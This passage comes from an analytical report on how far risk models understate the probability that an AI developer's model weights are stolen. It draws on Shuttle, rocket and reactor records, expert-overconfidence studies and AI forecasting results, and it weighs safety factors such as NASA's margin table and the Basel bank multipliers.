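A simpler check is to compare the estimates with the flight record. The Shuttle flew 135 times and NASA lost two crews, or one in about 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 1,000 throughout, the chance of two or more losses would have been under 1%, so the 1982 estimate was clearly too low. But the 1983 estimate of 1 in 35 was about twice the observed rate. The record is also consistent with the 1995 figure of 1 in 131, which implies a chance of more than a quarter of two or more losses, although the 1995 analysts already knew about Challenger. So not all the early estimates were too low, and a year of better analysis raised the estimated risk by a factor of at least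 28.

Before the two fatal shuttle accidents, engineers knew that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the shuttle. They underrated both dangers, largely because earlier flights had succeeded. An AI developer could make the same mistake with an old copy of its weights that has sat on a partner's server for two years without trouble.

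### Rockets and reactors

Benjamin and colleagues' data on rockets depend less on modelling. They examined 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1999. Fifteen of these flew at least five times, and 28% of those systems' first five launches failed (21 of 75). Across all 19 systems and all launches in the period, 7% failed (251 of 3,665). The early failure rate was about four times the overall rate.

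Part of that difference comes from which rockets flew most often. The Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets account for 1,573 of the launches, while India's early rockets, with 5 failures in 12 launches, hardly affect the total. Giving each of the 15 systems equal weight raises the overall failure rate to about 12%, and the early rate is then only 2.3 times the overall rate.

Another limit of the comparison is that most of these programmes never had a risk model, so nobody can say what one would have predicted. Benjamin and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over time to the discovery and removal of omitted risks, but better parts, more practice and better management also make rockets more reliable. Youngblood and Dezfuli point out that a curve of improving reliability reflects all of these influences together and only weakly predicts the risk of a first flight.

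The ratio of initial total risk to known risk varied widely between rockets. Benjamin and colleagues put it at about ten for Soyuz and Molniya, which Soviet engineers developed under extreme time pressure, about three for the American Atlas, and about one for Delta. Delta's designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. These ratios are rough. For example, Benjamin and colleagues estimated the initial failure rate of Atlas from the 19 launches it took to reach ten failures, and acknowledge that other methods give significantly higher or lower rates.

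Nuclear power provides a risk estimate that can be checked against later accidents. In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study estimated that an American reactor would have a core melt once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one per 2,000, or ten times the prediction.

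Three accidents are too few to establish the ratio, since the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.8 to 12 times the prediction. The figure of ten is even less reliable, because any count that stops soon after an accident makes the rate look high. In addition, the study covered American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a very different design.

Benjamin and colleagues note that the prediction was about right for the risks the study covered. They count only Fukushima as an accident from a known risk, which gives a rate of one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years. The study had not accounted for the inadequate instruments at Three Mile Island, and the operators' actions at Chernobyl were of a type risk analysts did not yet model. If this classification is right, the error came from missing routes to an accident, and better estimates of the listed routes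 would not have fixed it. But one accident can't confirm a rate, and some people would classify Fukushima as an underrated risk too.

Benjamin and colleagues also use data on how equipment becomes more reliable with experience. Early failure rates were up to 12 times the mature rates for some hydraulic and mechanical devices, and up to 6 times for army systems such as helicopters and radar. They halve these ratios to 6 and 3 to allow for better technology. If better technology accounted for a factor of 3 instead of 2, the ratios would be 4 and 2.

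The comparisons strongly suggest that first-generation risk models of complex new systems understate risk on average. A ratio of actual to modelled risk between 2 and 10 fits most of the comparisons, but the evidence cannot narrow that range. Delta shows, though, that the model of a system built from well-tested parts may omit almost no risk. NASA has turned these comparisons into a table of recommended margins.

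### How often the truth falls outside experts' ranges

A model can also mislead because the experts who supply its inputs are too sure of them. Researchers can test for this by asking experts to give ranges for quantities whose true values the researchers know or will later learn.

*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) compared old measurements of physical quantities, such as particle masses, with much more precise later ones. For each of 340 pairs, it checked how far the old value was from the new one relative to the old value's stated error. The blog Overcoming Bias summarises a similar 1986 study of physical constants by Henrion and Fischhoff.

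Psychologists find larger errors when they ask people directly. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) tested information technology professionals and university students. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 countries.

| Estimates | Share that should be right | Share that was right |
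|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements, within two standard errors (Shlyakhter) | 95% | 70–85% |
| Properties of particles (Henrion and Fischhoff) | 98% | 93% |
| Seven other sets of physical constants (Henrion and Fischhoff) | 98% | 43–93% |
| People's typical 90% ranges (McKenzie and colleagues) | 90% | About 50% |
| Statements that officials thought 90% likely (Friedman) | 90% | 58% |

In Shlyakhter's data, about 5% of the old measurements were off by more than four standard errors, roughly 700 times as many as a normal distribution predicts. He excluded any that were off by more than ten standard errors, so the full record was worse. He also compared population and energy forecasts with the outcomes and found even more overconfidence than in the measurements.

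Asking experts does not solve the problem. McKenzie and colleagues found that experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth than novices' ranges but were also narrower, so they contained the true value no more often. Both groups had wrongly expected the experts to be much less overconfident. A developer's security engineers may therefore give better central estimates of the four steps in the running example than outsiders would, but their ranges may be just as unreliable.

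The best data on professional risk assessments come from expert panels that the researcher Roger Cooke and others ran on subjects such as flood defences, gas pipelines and radioactive fallout. In *A study of expert overconfidence*, Lin and Bier (2008) analysed about 5,000 of these experts' 90% confidence ranges and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies and between experts in the same study. They concluded that it makes sense to give some experts more weight than others.

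*Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations* (Lin and Wang, 2009) reanalysed 4,562 of the ranges using a measure that reflects how far each one missed. On average, the ranges were 0.54 times as wide as they should have been. A few panels did well, including those on property rents and option prices, and the panel on composite materials was slightly underconfident. By this measure, differences between experts were smaller than differences between questions, and chance mattered more than either. Lin and Wang therefore doubt that testing experts to find the best ones would help much.

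A range that is too narrow can miss the truth on either side, so none of this shows that experts underestimate risk. Shlyakhter's model of overconfidence assumes that the central estimates are unbiased. But overconfidence still lowers the mean of a skewed distribution such as the one for theft. Suppose the range in the running example is too narrow by Lin and Wang's average, so the analyst widens it by dividing σ by 0.54 and leaves the median at 1%. The 95th percentile rises from 10% to 71%. The mean, with the theft probability capped at 100%, rises from 2.7% to about 10%, twice the tolerance. This is only an illustration, because Lin and Wang measured ranges for ordinary quantities, not for the logarithms of probabilities.

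### Forecasts of AI and hacking ability

Theft models also depend on how good attackers' tools will be, and several recent tests show how well people predict that. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people's forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025. On Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI used in its risk models, the best score at the time of the survey was 35%. The median forecast was 62%, and the actual result was 82%. General scepticism about AI did not cause the error, since half the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Part of the error may have come from a belief that developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

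The other results were mixed. The median forecasts for research engineering and mathematics were almost exactly right, while the forecast for fixing software problems was too high, at 88% compared with an actual 81%. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did. A single event forecast at 30% is no evidence of bias, but Epoch AI found that the forecasters had underestimated how much AI could help non-experts.

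Forecasts over a longer period were worse. A 2022 tournament collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters (forecasters with strong records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 questions with known answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025.

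The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Their tendency to guess low was therefore specific to AI. An analyst who used their AI forecasts to model attackers' tools would probably have set the attackers' chance of success too low, though better AI also helps defenders.

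These forecasts concern abilities, so even if they were accurate, the analyst would still have to estimate how many attackers will use those abilities. In SaferAI's study, Murray and colleagues found that experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities of success. One expert gave the same estimates for every task on a benchmark, regardless of difficulty. Nobody can yet compare the experts' estimates with outcomes, so the study offers no evidence on whether they are too high or too low.

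### Evidence that estimates can be too high

Analysts who want to be safe often choose a high value for every input. In one example, Shlyakhter modelled a child's lifetime risk of cancer from swallowing soil that contains benzene. Taking the 95th percentile for the benzene concentration, the amount of soil swallowed and the potency of benzene, along with a low body weight, gives a risk of 8.8 in a billion. This is about 55 times the central estimate that follows from his distributions, and more than six times the 95th percentile of the modelled risk.

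Shlyakhter then widened the distributions to allow for the overconfidence typical of physical measurements, which raised the 95th percentile to about the cautious figure. He called the match a coincidence and noted that the cautious figure would be too low if the inputs were as unreliable as energy forecasts. So combining cautious inputs can offset overconfidence, but the analyst cannot know by how much.

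Cautious assumptions can easily build up in a theft model in the same way, for instance if the analyst bases every input on RAND's scores, which assume the most capable attacker in each class and a poorly defended victim.

Friedman found that national security officials were also especially prone to false positives, meaning that they too often thought false statements were true. He suggests that this may help explain why governments exaggerate threats and overrate the chance that the status quo will change. Officials asked whether a foreign state will steal a developer's weights might therefore say yes too readily. However, his data come from surveys of officials' intuitions, and two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

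Some formal intelligence work has a better record. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them underconfident, meaning that events they thought likely happened more often than they had predicted. American judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first but improved over time. A theft estimate from an organisation that regularly scores its own forecasts would need less correction than one from a team that has never done so.

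Predicted attacks that don't happen are hard to interpret, because a year without a known theft is weak evidence that the risk is low, and thefts can go unnoticed. A forecaster who always predicted "no theft" would look accurate in most years. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute found that a rule predicting no change beat individual forecasters in its tournament, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

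Looking only at famous accidents exaggerates how often models underestimate risk. Suppose analysts correctly give each of 100 projects a 1% chance of disaster. On average, one project will have a disaster, and anyone who studies only that project will conclude that its analysts were badly wrong. The Shuttle and the three reactor accidents drew attention to the risk models involved, but few people examine the risk model of a system that worked. Benjamin and colleagues' rocket data are less biased in this way because they include successful programmes, such as Japan's H-series rockets, which had one failure in 30 launches.

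Correcting an error in an estimated theft probability of 1% could lower it by at most one percentage point, but could raise it by up to 99. Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues that correcting a mistake in an estimate of an existential risk will usually lower the estimate. This is plausible for an estimate near the top of its possible range, which has little room to rise, but an estimate of 1% is near the bottom.

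### From accidents to attackers

Some causes of low estimates apply to theft as much as to accidents. Analysts can miss a route, underrate a known weakness because it has never caused trouble, or stop work once the estimate is low enough. The contrast between Atlas and Delta probably carries over too, because a developer that stores weights on new hardware with new software has had less chance to find the flaws than one that uses systems with a long history. RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was highly uncertain.

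An attacker looks for weaknesses. If one server in 100 holds a copy of the weights and is unprotected, a random fault has a 1% chance of hitting that server, but an attacker who can try them all will find it. A flaw that adds almost nothing to the risk of an accident can therefore account for most of the risk of theft. This is a reason to think that omitted routes matter more for theft than for accidents, and no ratio from rockets or reactors accounts for it.

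Developers also cannot count on learning from thefts as rocket engineers learn from failures. Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk of a new launch system typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers found the cause of each failure and removed it. Rocket failures are obvious, but a developer may not notice a theft, and then it cannot fix the flaw behind it. Attackers who fail can also try something else. The probability of theft can jump when another company releases a product, as the tests on the UK institute's hardest network suggest, but such a release does not make a rocket more likely to fail.

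Other differences make theft less likely than a model of accidents would imply. Attackers have limited resources and can decide that a target is not worth the effort. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, so even they have to choose between AI developers and their other espionage targets. Fear of retaliation may also deter some attackers. A model that assumes every capable attacker will try therefore overstates the chance of an attempt. Once an attack is under way, a security team can respond to it.

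The historical ratios are therefore better evidence that a theft model may understate risk than of how much it does. Whether an estimate is too low or too high also depends on how the analyst built the model. The 1% in the running example is probably too low, because it comes from central estimates for one route, with nothing added for bribery, forgotten copies or better tools. If the analyst had instead used the top of the range for all four steps, the result would have been 12%, which is already very cautious. Multiplying that by five because of the Shuttle's history would give 60%, which none of the evidence supports.

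## Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor

The simplest way to allow for omitted risk is to multiply the modelled theft probability by a fixed number. NASA has published suggested multipliers for spacecraft risk estimates. Structural engineers have used safety factors for much longer, but their numbers mean something different.

### Safety factors in structural engineering

If a bridge has a safety factor of 2, its designers have calculated that it can carry twice the heaviest load it will meet in practice. The term goes back at least to an 1858 engineering manual, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. Engineers often set separate factors for separate ways of failing, such as bending permanently out of shape or cracking after years of repeated loading. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists five sources of failure that the factors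 are meant to cover:

1. loads heavier than the designers foresaw;
2. material weaker than they foresaw;
3. a flawed theory of how the structure fails;
4. a way of failing that nobody knows about;
5. human error, for example in the design.

Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with probability distributions, but they rarely have enough data about the extremes. Two distributions can fit the same strength tests about equally well but give very different probabilities for an exceptionally weak beam.

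Flawed theories, unknown ways of failing and design errors are harder to deal with, because they are mistakes in the calculation or its assumptions. Hansson doubts that anyone can give them a meaningful probability, since it is difficult to see how a calculation could include the chance that it is wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the chance of sinking extremely low, and lifeboats would cost over $1 billion for each life they were expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway.

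This is a good argument for having some protection against a wrong model, but it gives a regulator no reason to choose a factor of 5 over a factor of 2.

Some engineers would rather replace safety factors with the probability of failure. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that load and strength both vary, so their ratio has a distribution, and no single value of it has engineering significance. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both approaches, because risk models help them set priorities and measure how much a safety measure helps, while factors deal with dangers that have no meaningful probability. Practice is closer to their position. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, notes that probabilistic methods should in principle handle every uncertainty, but that engineers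 still use other safety concepts, such as designing for robustness.

*Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes such rules as methods for making decisions from incomplete data, not as criteria for what makes a decision right. A regulator could therefore require a factor of 5 without believing that the true risk is five times the estimate. NASA uses its factors for a more ambitious purpose, to estimate the total risk.

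### A factor on load is not a factor on probability

Suppose a bridge's strength divided by its load has a lognormal distribution with median F, and the natural logarithm of that ratio has a standard deviation of s. The bridge fails if the ratio is below 1, so

P(failure) = Φ(−ln F / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. If s is 0.3, a factor of 1.5 gives a failure probability of about 9%, a factor of 2 gives 1%, and a factor of 3 gives about 1 in 8,000. Doubling the factor from 1.5 to 3 makes failure about 700 times less likely. The result also depends heavily on s. With a factor of 2, reducing s from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the failure probability from 1% to about 1 in 3,800.

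Doubling a theft probability has a much smaller effect. It turns 2.7% into 5.3%, and a developer can offset it by halving the modelled risk. So the long success of factors around 2 in construction is not evidence that a factor of 2 is enough for a probability.

In computer security, the closest equivalent of a load factor would be to build defences against an attacker with twice the expected budget. A developer that expects a crime syndicate to spend $1 million could prepare for one that spends $2 million. This may be a sensible precaution, but nobody knows how much it would lower the probability of theft.

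### NASA's guideline table

NASA has long required its suppliers to keep reserves for cost, schedule and mass, but it had no such rule for the probability of an accident. In 2014, its outside safety advisers called for "a healthy margin" between the calculated risk of its new rocket and crew capsule and the maximum acceptable risk. Benjamin and colleagues used their historical comparisons to develop guidelines for how large that margin should be.

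The margin ratio is the omitted risk divided by the modelled risk. The total risk is the sum of the two, so the safety factor is the margin ratio plus 1.

| Margin ratio | Total factor | Conditions | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | Several launch systems after 125 flights |
| About 1 | 2 | New system, at most mild time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, no significantly new technology | Delta |
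| About 2 | 3 | New technology and moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least equal to safety and fairly hierarchical management; or new technology and significant time pressure, with safety first and inclusive management | Atlas; the Shuttle, had the improvements made after the Columbia accident been in place from the start |
| About 4 | 5 | New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least equal to safety and fairly hierarchical management | The Shuttle |
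| Up to 9 | Up to 10 | Technology well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, highly hierarchical management | Soyuz and Molniya |

"New technology" here includes new combinations of existing technology and designs scaled up beyond what engineers understand. Benjamin and colleagues consider a margin ratio of 4 typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience. They offer the table as a guide to typical ratios, not as a rule for every case. Most of the data behind it come from spaceflight.

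The table is less precise than it looks. Delta is the precedent for a factor of 2, but its estimated total risk was about equal to its known risk, which would imply a factor of 1. One set of conditions for a factor of 3 differs from the conditions for a factor of 5 only in whether time pressure is "moderate" or "significant", and reviewers could easily disagree about which applies.

An AI developer that is racing its competitors and keeps its weights on new hardware fits the conditions for a factor of 5 fairly well. If its managers actually put security ahead of release dates and listen to junior engineers, a factor of 3 is easier to defend. None of the precedents involved an attacker looking for routes the model had omitted, so even a good match to one of the rows is only a rough guide to theft.

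### The factors applied to the running example

The factor should multiply the mean. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) reports that NASA compares a spacecraft's mean probability of losing the crew with a safety threshold. In the running example, an analyst who multiplied the median of 1% by 5 would get exactly 5% and pass the developer, whereas multiplying the mean of 2.7% by 5 gives 13.5%. Multiplying the 95th percentile would risk counting the same uncertainty twice.

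| Factor | Mean theft probability after multiplying | Highest modelled mean that passes | Highest modelled median that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 2.5% | 0.94% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 1.7% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 13% | 1.0% | 0.38% |
| 10 | 27% | 0.5% | 0.19% |

The last column assumes that the error factor stays at 10. The break-even factor is 5/2.66, or about 1.9, so the developer fails with every factor that NASA suggests for a new system, though only narrowly with a factor of 2. With a margin ratio of 0.8, the result would be 4.8% and the developer would pass, but rocket data are too imprecise to distinguish 0.8 from "about 1".

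Dividing the tolerance by the safety factor gives the same verdict as multiplying the estimate by it. With a factor of 5, the 5% tolerance becomes a 1% limit on the modelled mean, and the other 4 percentage points are the safety margin. Dezfuli and colleagues describe the calculation as subtracting the margin from the threshold to get a limit on the modelled risk. A developer over that limit can reduce the modelled risk or justify a smaller margin by changing its working practices, for example by relaxing a deadline. Reducing the factor from 5 to 3 would raise the limit to 1.7%, but the running example would still exceed it.

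Dezfuli and colleagues also divide the burden of proof. The organisation that builds the system has to show that its modelled risk is within the limit, and the organisation above it has to show that the limit leaves enough room for omitted risk. For weight theft, this would mean the regulator chooses the factor. Developers choosing their own factor would be unlikely to describe their management as hierarchical and rushed, particularly if doing so halved their allowed risk.

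### Why the margin is a ratio

A regulator could instead add a fixed amount for omitted risk, say 3 percentage points, to every developer's estimate. Benjamin and colleagues prefer a ratio because measures against a known danger often reduce unknown ones too. After foam damaged the Shuttle Columbia, NASA began photographing each Shuttle's surface in orbit, and the photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. After the Three Mile Island accident, engineers redesigned control-room instruments, and the new designs help operators in many kinds of emergency.

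Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that this works only for measures with broad effects. A limit on how fast data can leave the network, unlike a fix for one software flaw, makes theft harder by almost any route, including routes the analyst never thought of.

With a factor of 5, the running example has a modelled risk of 2.7% and an omitted risk of about 10.7%. Suppose the developer fixes a single flaw and halves the modelled risk to 1.3%. Multiplying by 5 again gives 6.7%, as if the omitted risk had also halved. If the fix did nothing about the omitted routes, the total is still about 12%. A regulator can avoid this underestimate by keeping the omitted risk at its old value until the developer shows that a new control also works against routes outside the model.

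### The model must be full in scope

NASA's factors do not apply when analysts knowingly leave important sources of risk out of the model. Benjamin and colleagues also assume that the modelled risk is consistent with results from similar systems that have long operating experience and full risk models.

The running example meets neither condition. Its four steps describe one way of breaking in, and the analyst already knows about bribery and forgotten copies. Those routes belong in the model, with their own estimates, before anyone applies a safety factor. If bribery adds an independent 1% chance of theft, the mean rises from 2.7% to 3.6%, and the largest factor that passes falls from 1.9 to 1.4.

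Nobody can meet the second condition yet, because no AI developer has a long, reliable record of thefts to compare with a full model. A factor of 3 or 5 for theft is therefore a judgement informed by NASA's table, and a regulator shouldn't present it as a NASA-approved number.

### Large probabilities

Multiplication breaks down when the modelled probability is high. If the chance of theft by a leading intelligence service is 30%, a factor of 5 gives 150%. One way to avoid this is to multiply the odds, which are the probability of theft divided by the probability of no theft:

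odds = 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43

0.43 × 5 = 2.14

probability = 2.14 / (1 + 2.14) = 68%

For small probabilities, the two methods give nearly the same result. In the running example, the mean rises to 12% with the odds method and 13% with direct multiplication, and the break-even factor is still 1.9.

The odds method is only a convention. We could instead treat a factor of 5 as five independent routes that each have the modelled probability, which would turn the 30% into 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. We can't tell from data on rockets and reactors whether this or the odds method's 68% is closer to the truth, but a regulator with a tolerance of 5% would refuse in either case.

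The order of averaging and multiplying also matters when the analyst multiplies the odds, but not when multiplying the probability directly. The developer with a 90% chance of facing a 0.2% risk and a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that raises it to 25% has a mean risk of 2.7%. Multiplying the odds of that mean by 5 gives 12%. Multiplying the odds in each case first gives 1.0% and 62.5%, which have a weighted average of 7.1%. The second calculation is more sensible if the omitted routes are in proportion to the modelled risk in each case, because a 25% risk cannot rise by as large a factor as a 0.2% risk.

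### Why NASA's margin shrinks with experience

NASA sets a safety threshold for a spacecraft's first flights and a stricter goal for the long run. Dezfuli and colleagues expect the margin for omitted risk to shrink between the two, as tests and flights reveal what the model left out. In the guideline table, the margin reaches zero after 125 flights. If a new launch system's total risk starts at 5 times the modelled risk and halves about every 40 flights, while the modelled risk stays the same, the two become equal after a little over 90 flights.

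An AI developer that faces one campaign a year would need more than 90 years to gain the same experience. A campaign adds to that experience only if the developer learns from it. A developer that notices only a third of thefts will find the flaws behind them about a third as fast.

Theft is also irreversible. After NASA lost crews and vehicles, it could redesign the Shuttle to make the next flight safer. A developer can close the route that a thief used, but this protects only its later models, because the thief still has the weights. A scheme that starts with a loose threshold and tightens it accepts some early losses in order to learn from them, which is hard to justify if the first loss could do most of the damage.

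Attack exercises are a better reason to reduce the factor, because they can reveal a route the risk model omits without anyone stealing the weights. If several different teams have found routes, the developer has closed them, and further teams find nothing new, the risk model probably omits less than it did before. The developer would have to reverse some of that reduction whenever it moved the weights to a new kind of system or attackers acquired much better tools. NASA similarly requires the 125 uses to be of the same or an equivalent system.

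### The completeness factor

A single factor of 5 hides how uncertain the omitted risk is. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, use a distribution instead. They define a completeness factor, C, as the share of the total risk that the model has captured:

C = modelled risk / total risk

The multiplier is therefore 1/C. In Everett and Dezfuli's illustration, C has a beta distribution, a type of curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 6 and 14, which give a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. They describe this as roughly consistent with NASA's guidelines for new systems built under moderate to significant time pressure, such as the Shuttle.

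It is tempting to calculate the multiplier as 1/0.3, or 3.3, but the expected multiplier is higher. Suppose C is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4. Its mean is 0.3, but the multipliers are 5 and 2.5, which average 3.75. A low value of C raises the multiplier by more than an equally distant high value lowers it. For a beta distribution with parameters a and b, where a is greater than 1, the exact result is

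mean of 1/C = (a + b − 1) / (a − 1) = 19/5 = 3.8

If C is independent of the modelled probability, the running example's mean becomes 2.7% × 3.8, or about 10%. The developer also fails with a multiplier of 3.3, but the choice of multiplier could change the verdict for a safer developer. For example, a modelled mean of 1.4% becomes 4.7% with a multiplier of 3.3 and 5.3% with 3.8.

The same distribution gives a 90% chance that the multiplier is between about 2.1 and 6.8, and a chance of under 2% that it is below the break-even value of 1.9. These figures are only as reliable as the parameters 6 and 14, which Everett and Dezfuli chose to illustrate the method and which nobody has tested on theft. A beta distribution also can't go above 1, so using one assumes that the model never overstates the risk. That assumption would be poor if the analyst had already used cautious values for every step.

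The analyst should apply the multiplier once, to the theft probability for the whole route, because applying 3.8 to each of the four steps would multiply that probability by about 208.

Everett and Dezfuli's full method starts with what experts believe about the total risk, based on similar systems, and then treats the model's result as evidence. In their example, experts expect a failure probability of about 30% and the model gives 10%. Multiplying the 10% by 3.8 would give 38%, but combining it with the experts' belief gives 32%. They show how a risk that is acceptable with very high confidence under the original model can become probably unacceptable.

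The method also makes better use of a record of successes. Such a record hardly changes the modelled risk, which the analyst built from data on individual parts, but it is strong evidence against a large unknown danger. To keep the total below 100%, Everett and Dezfuli treat the modelled and omitted risks as two independent routes to failure. With risks of 2.7% and 10.7%, the total is 13.0%, slightly less than their sum.

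The failure rate of launch vehicles has historically levelled off at around one in 200 launches, so Everett and Dezfuli would doubt a claim that a new design fails less than once in 500. There is no comparable record for weight theft, so a regulator could start with security experts' direct estimates of the yearly risk, but would need to collect them before the experts saw the risk model's result.

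### The multiplier for bank capital

Bank regulators have used a safety factor since the 1990s. Banks estimate their value-at-risk, a loss they expect to exceed only a small share of the time, such as 1%. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, originally required banks to hold capital of at least three times this amount, rising to four times for banks whose models had a poor record. Regulators can check these models far more often than anyone can check a model of AI theft.

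*Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013) summarises a justification for the range from 3 to 4 that Stahl published in 1997. Suppose a bank knows the standard deviation of its profits and losses but not the shape of their distribution. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of a result at least q standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/q², whatever the shape. If the distribution is symmetrical, at most half of that chance is on the side of losses. The worst possible 1% limit is therefore where

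1/(2q²) = 0.01

so q = 7.07. For a normal distribution, the 1% limit is 2.33 standard deviations from the mean. A bank that wrongly assumed a normal distribution could need to multiply its estimate by 7.07/2.33, or about 3.

Without the symmetry assumption, the same reasoning gives q = 10 and a multiplier of 4.3. *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications* (Mercadier and Strobel, 2021) derives a tighter limit, and so a less severe worst case, for distributions with a single peak.

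This argument covers only a mistake about the shape of the distribution. It assumes that the bank has the right standard deviation and has left nothing out, so it doesn't protect against the kind of error that NASA's table addresses. The bank multiplier also applies to an amount of money, which makes it more like a factor on load, so the number 3 has no special meaning for a theft probability. If losses follow a normal distribution, tripling the limit cuts the chance of exceeding it from 1% to about 1 in 700 billion, but in Chebyshev's worst case the chance of exceeding the tripled limit is still 1%.

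A fixed multiplier also does nothing to encourage honest estimates. In *The Cost of Conservatism*, Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries (1998) argued that most methods of the time underestimated value-at-risk, and that the rules might give banks a reason to underestimate it as much as possible. Even with the multiplier, a lower estimate meant that a bank had to hold less capital. AI developers would have the same incentive to underestimate risk under a fixed factor of 5.

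The minimum of 3 is out of date. In the version of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* effective from January 2023, the multiplier starts at 1.5. Banks also now apply it to a different measure, expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. They calculate this as if markets were in the most damaging 12 months for their portfolio since at least 2007. Because the measure has changed too, the fall from 3 to 1.5 does not mean the rules are half as cautious. *The Tower of Basel III*, by the consultancy Grant Thornton, describes how the EU, the UK and the US have implemented the revised rules differently.

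The standard also covers risks that a bank can't model properly. The bank must work out its losses in a severe scenario, and if it can't produce one that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the largest possible loss. A regulator of AI developers could do something similar for a known theft route with no usable estimates, by setting the probability of every unsupported step to 1 instead of relying on a general safety factor to cover the route.

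The most useful part of the bank rule is the link between the multiplier and the model's record. Each trading day, the bank compares its result with a loss that its model gives only a 1% chance of exceeding. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the multiplier by the number of days in the last 250 on which the loss was larger:

| Failed forecasts in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
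| 5 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | 2.00, and the supervisor may ban the model |

An accurate model would fail 2.5 times a year on average. If its failures were independent, it would fail five or more times in about 11% of years, so some banks with accurate models receive a penalty. It would fail ten or more times in about 0.03% of years.

A theft model makes one forecast a year, and the developer may not find out whether it was right. Bank regulators have a similar problem with the risk that borrowers default. Their standard is a loss so large that it should occur in only one year in 1,000. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision accepts that banks can't test a model of such losses directly against results, and tells them to rely more on indirect methods such as stress tests and sensitivity analysis.

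A regulator of AI developers could still score forecasts that can be checked more often. Before each attack exercise, the developer's staff could state the probability that the testers will pass each step. If the staff gave each of 20 independent attempts at a step a 0.2 chance of success and the testers succeeded in 8, the staff were probably too optimistic. If their forecasts were accurate, 8 or more attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time. The developer should then correct its estimate for that step. The regulator would also have a reason to raise the safety factor for the whole risk model, because the same staff estimated the steps that nobody has tested.

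## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

Multiplying a risk estimate by a safety factor has no effect if the estimate is zero. If an analyst concludes that theft is impossible, the developer passes with any of NASA's factors, however poor the analysis. To allow for a bad analysis, the decision-maker has to add an amount that does not depend on its result.

### The sound case and the unsound case

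Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk analysis gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that its argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, and a theft could happen either way, so the full probability is the sum over the two cases:

P(theft) = P(theft if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(theft if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

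The arithmetic is the same as for the developer whose defences may have a hidden flaw, except that here the possible flaw is in the analysis.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the theft model is unsound, and a 30% yearly risk of theft if it is. The running example's mean of 2.7% becomes

0.9 × 2.7% + 0.1 × 30% = 5.4%

which is over the tolerance. If the 30% stays fixed, the total reaches 5% when the chance of unsoundness is about 8.5%.

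Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. For theft, the theory might be that an attack is a chain of steps with stable probabilities. The model is the particular four steps and their values, and the calculation is the spreadsheet or simulation that combines them. All three have to hold up:

P(sound) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculation)

With probabilities of 99%, 93% and 98%, the argument has a 90% chance of being sound.

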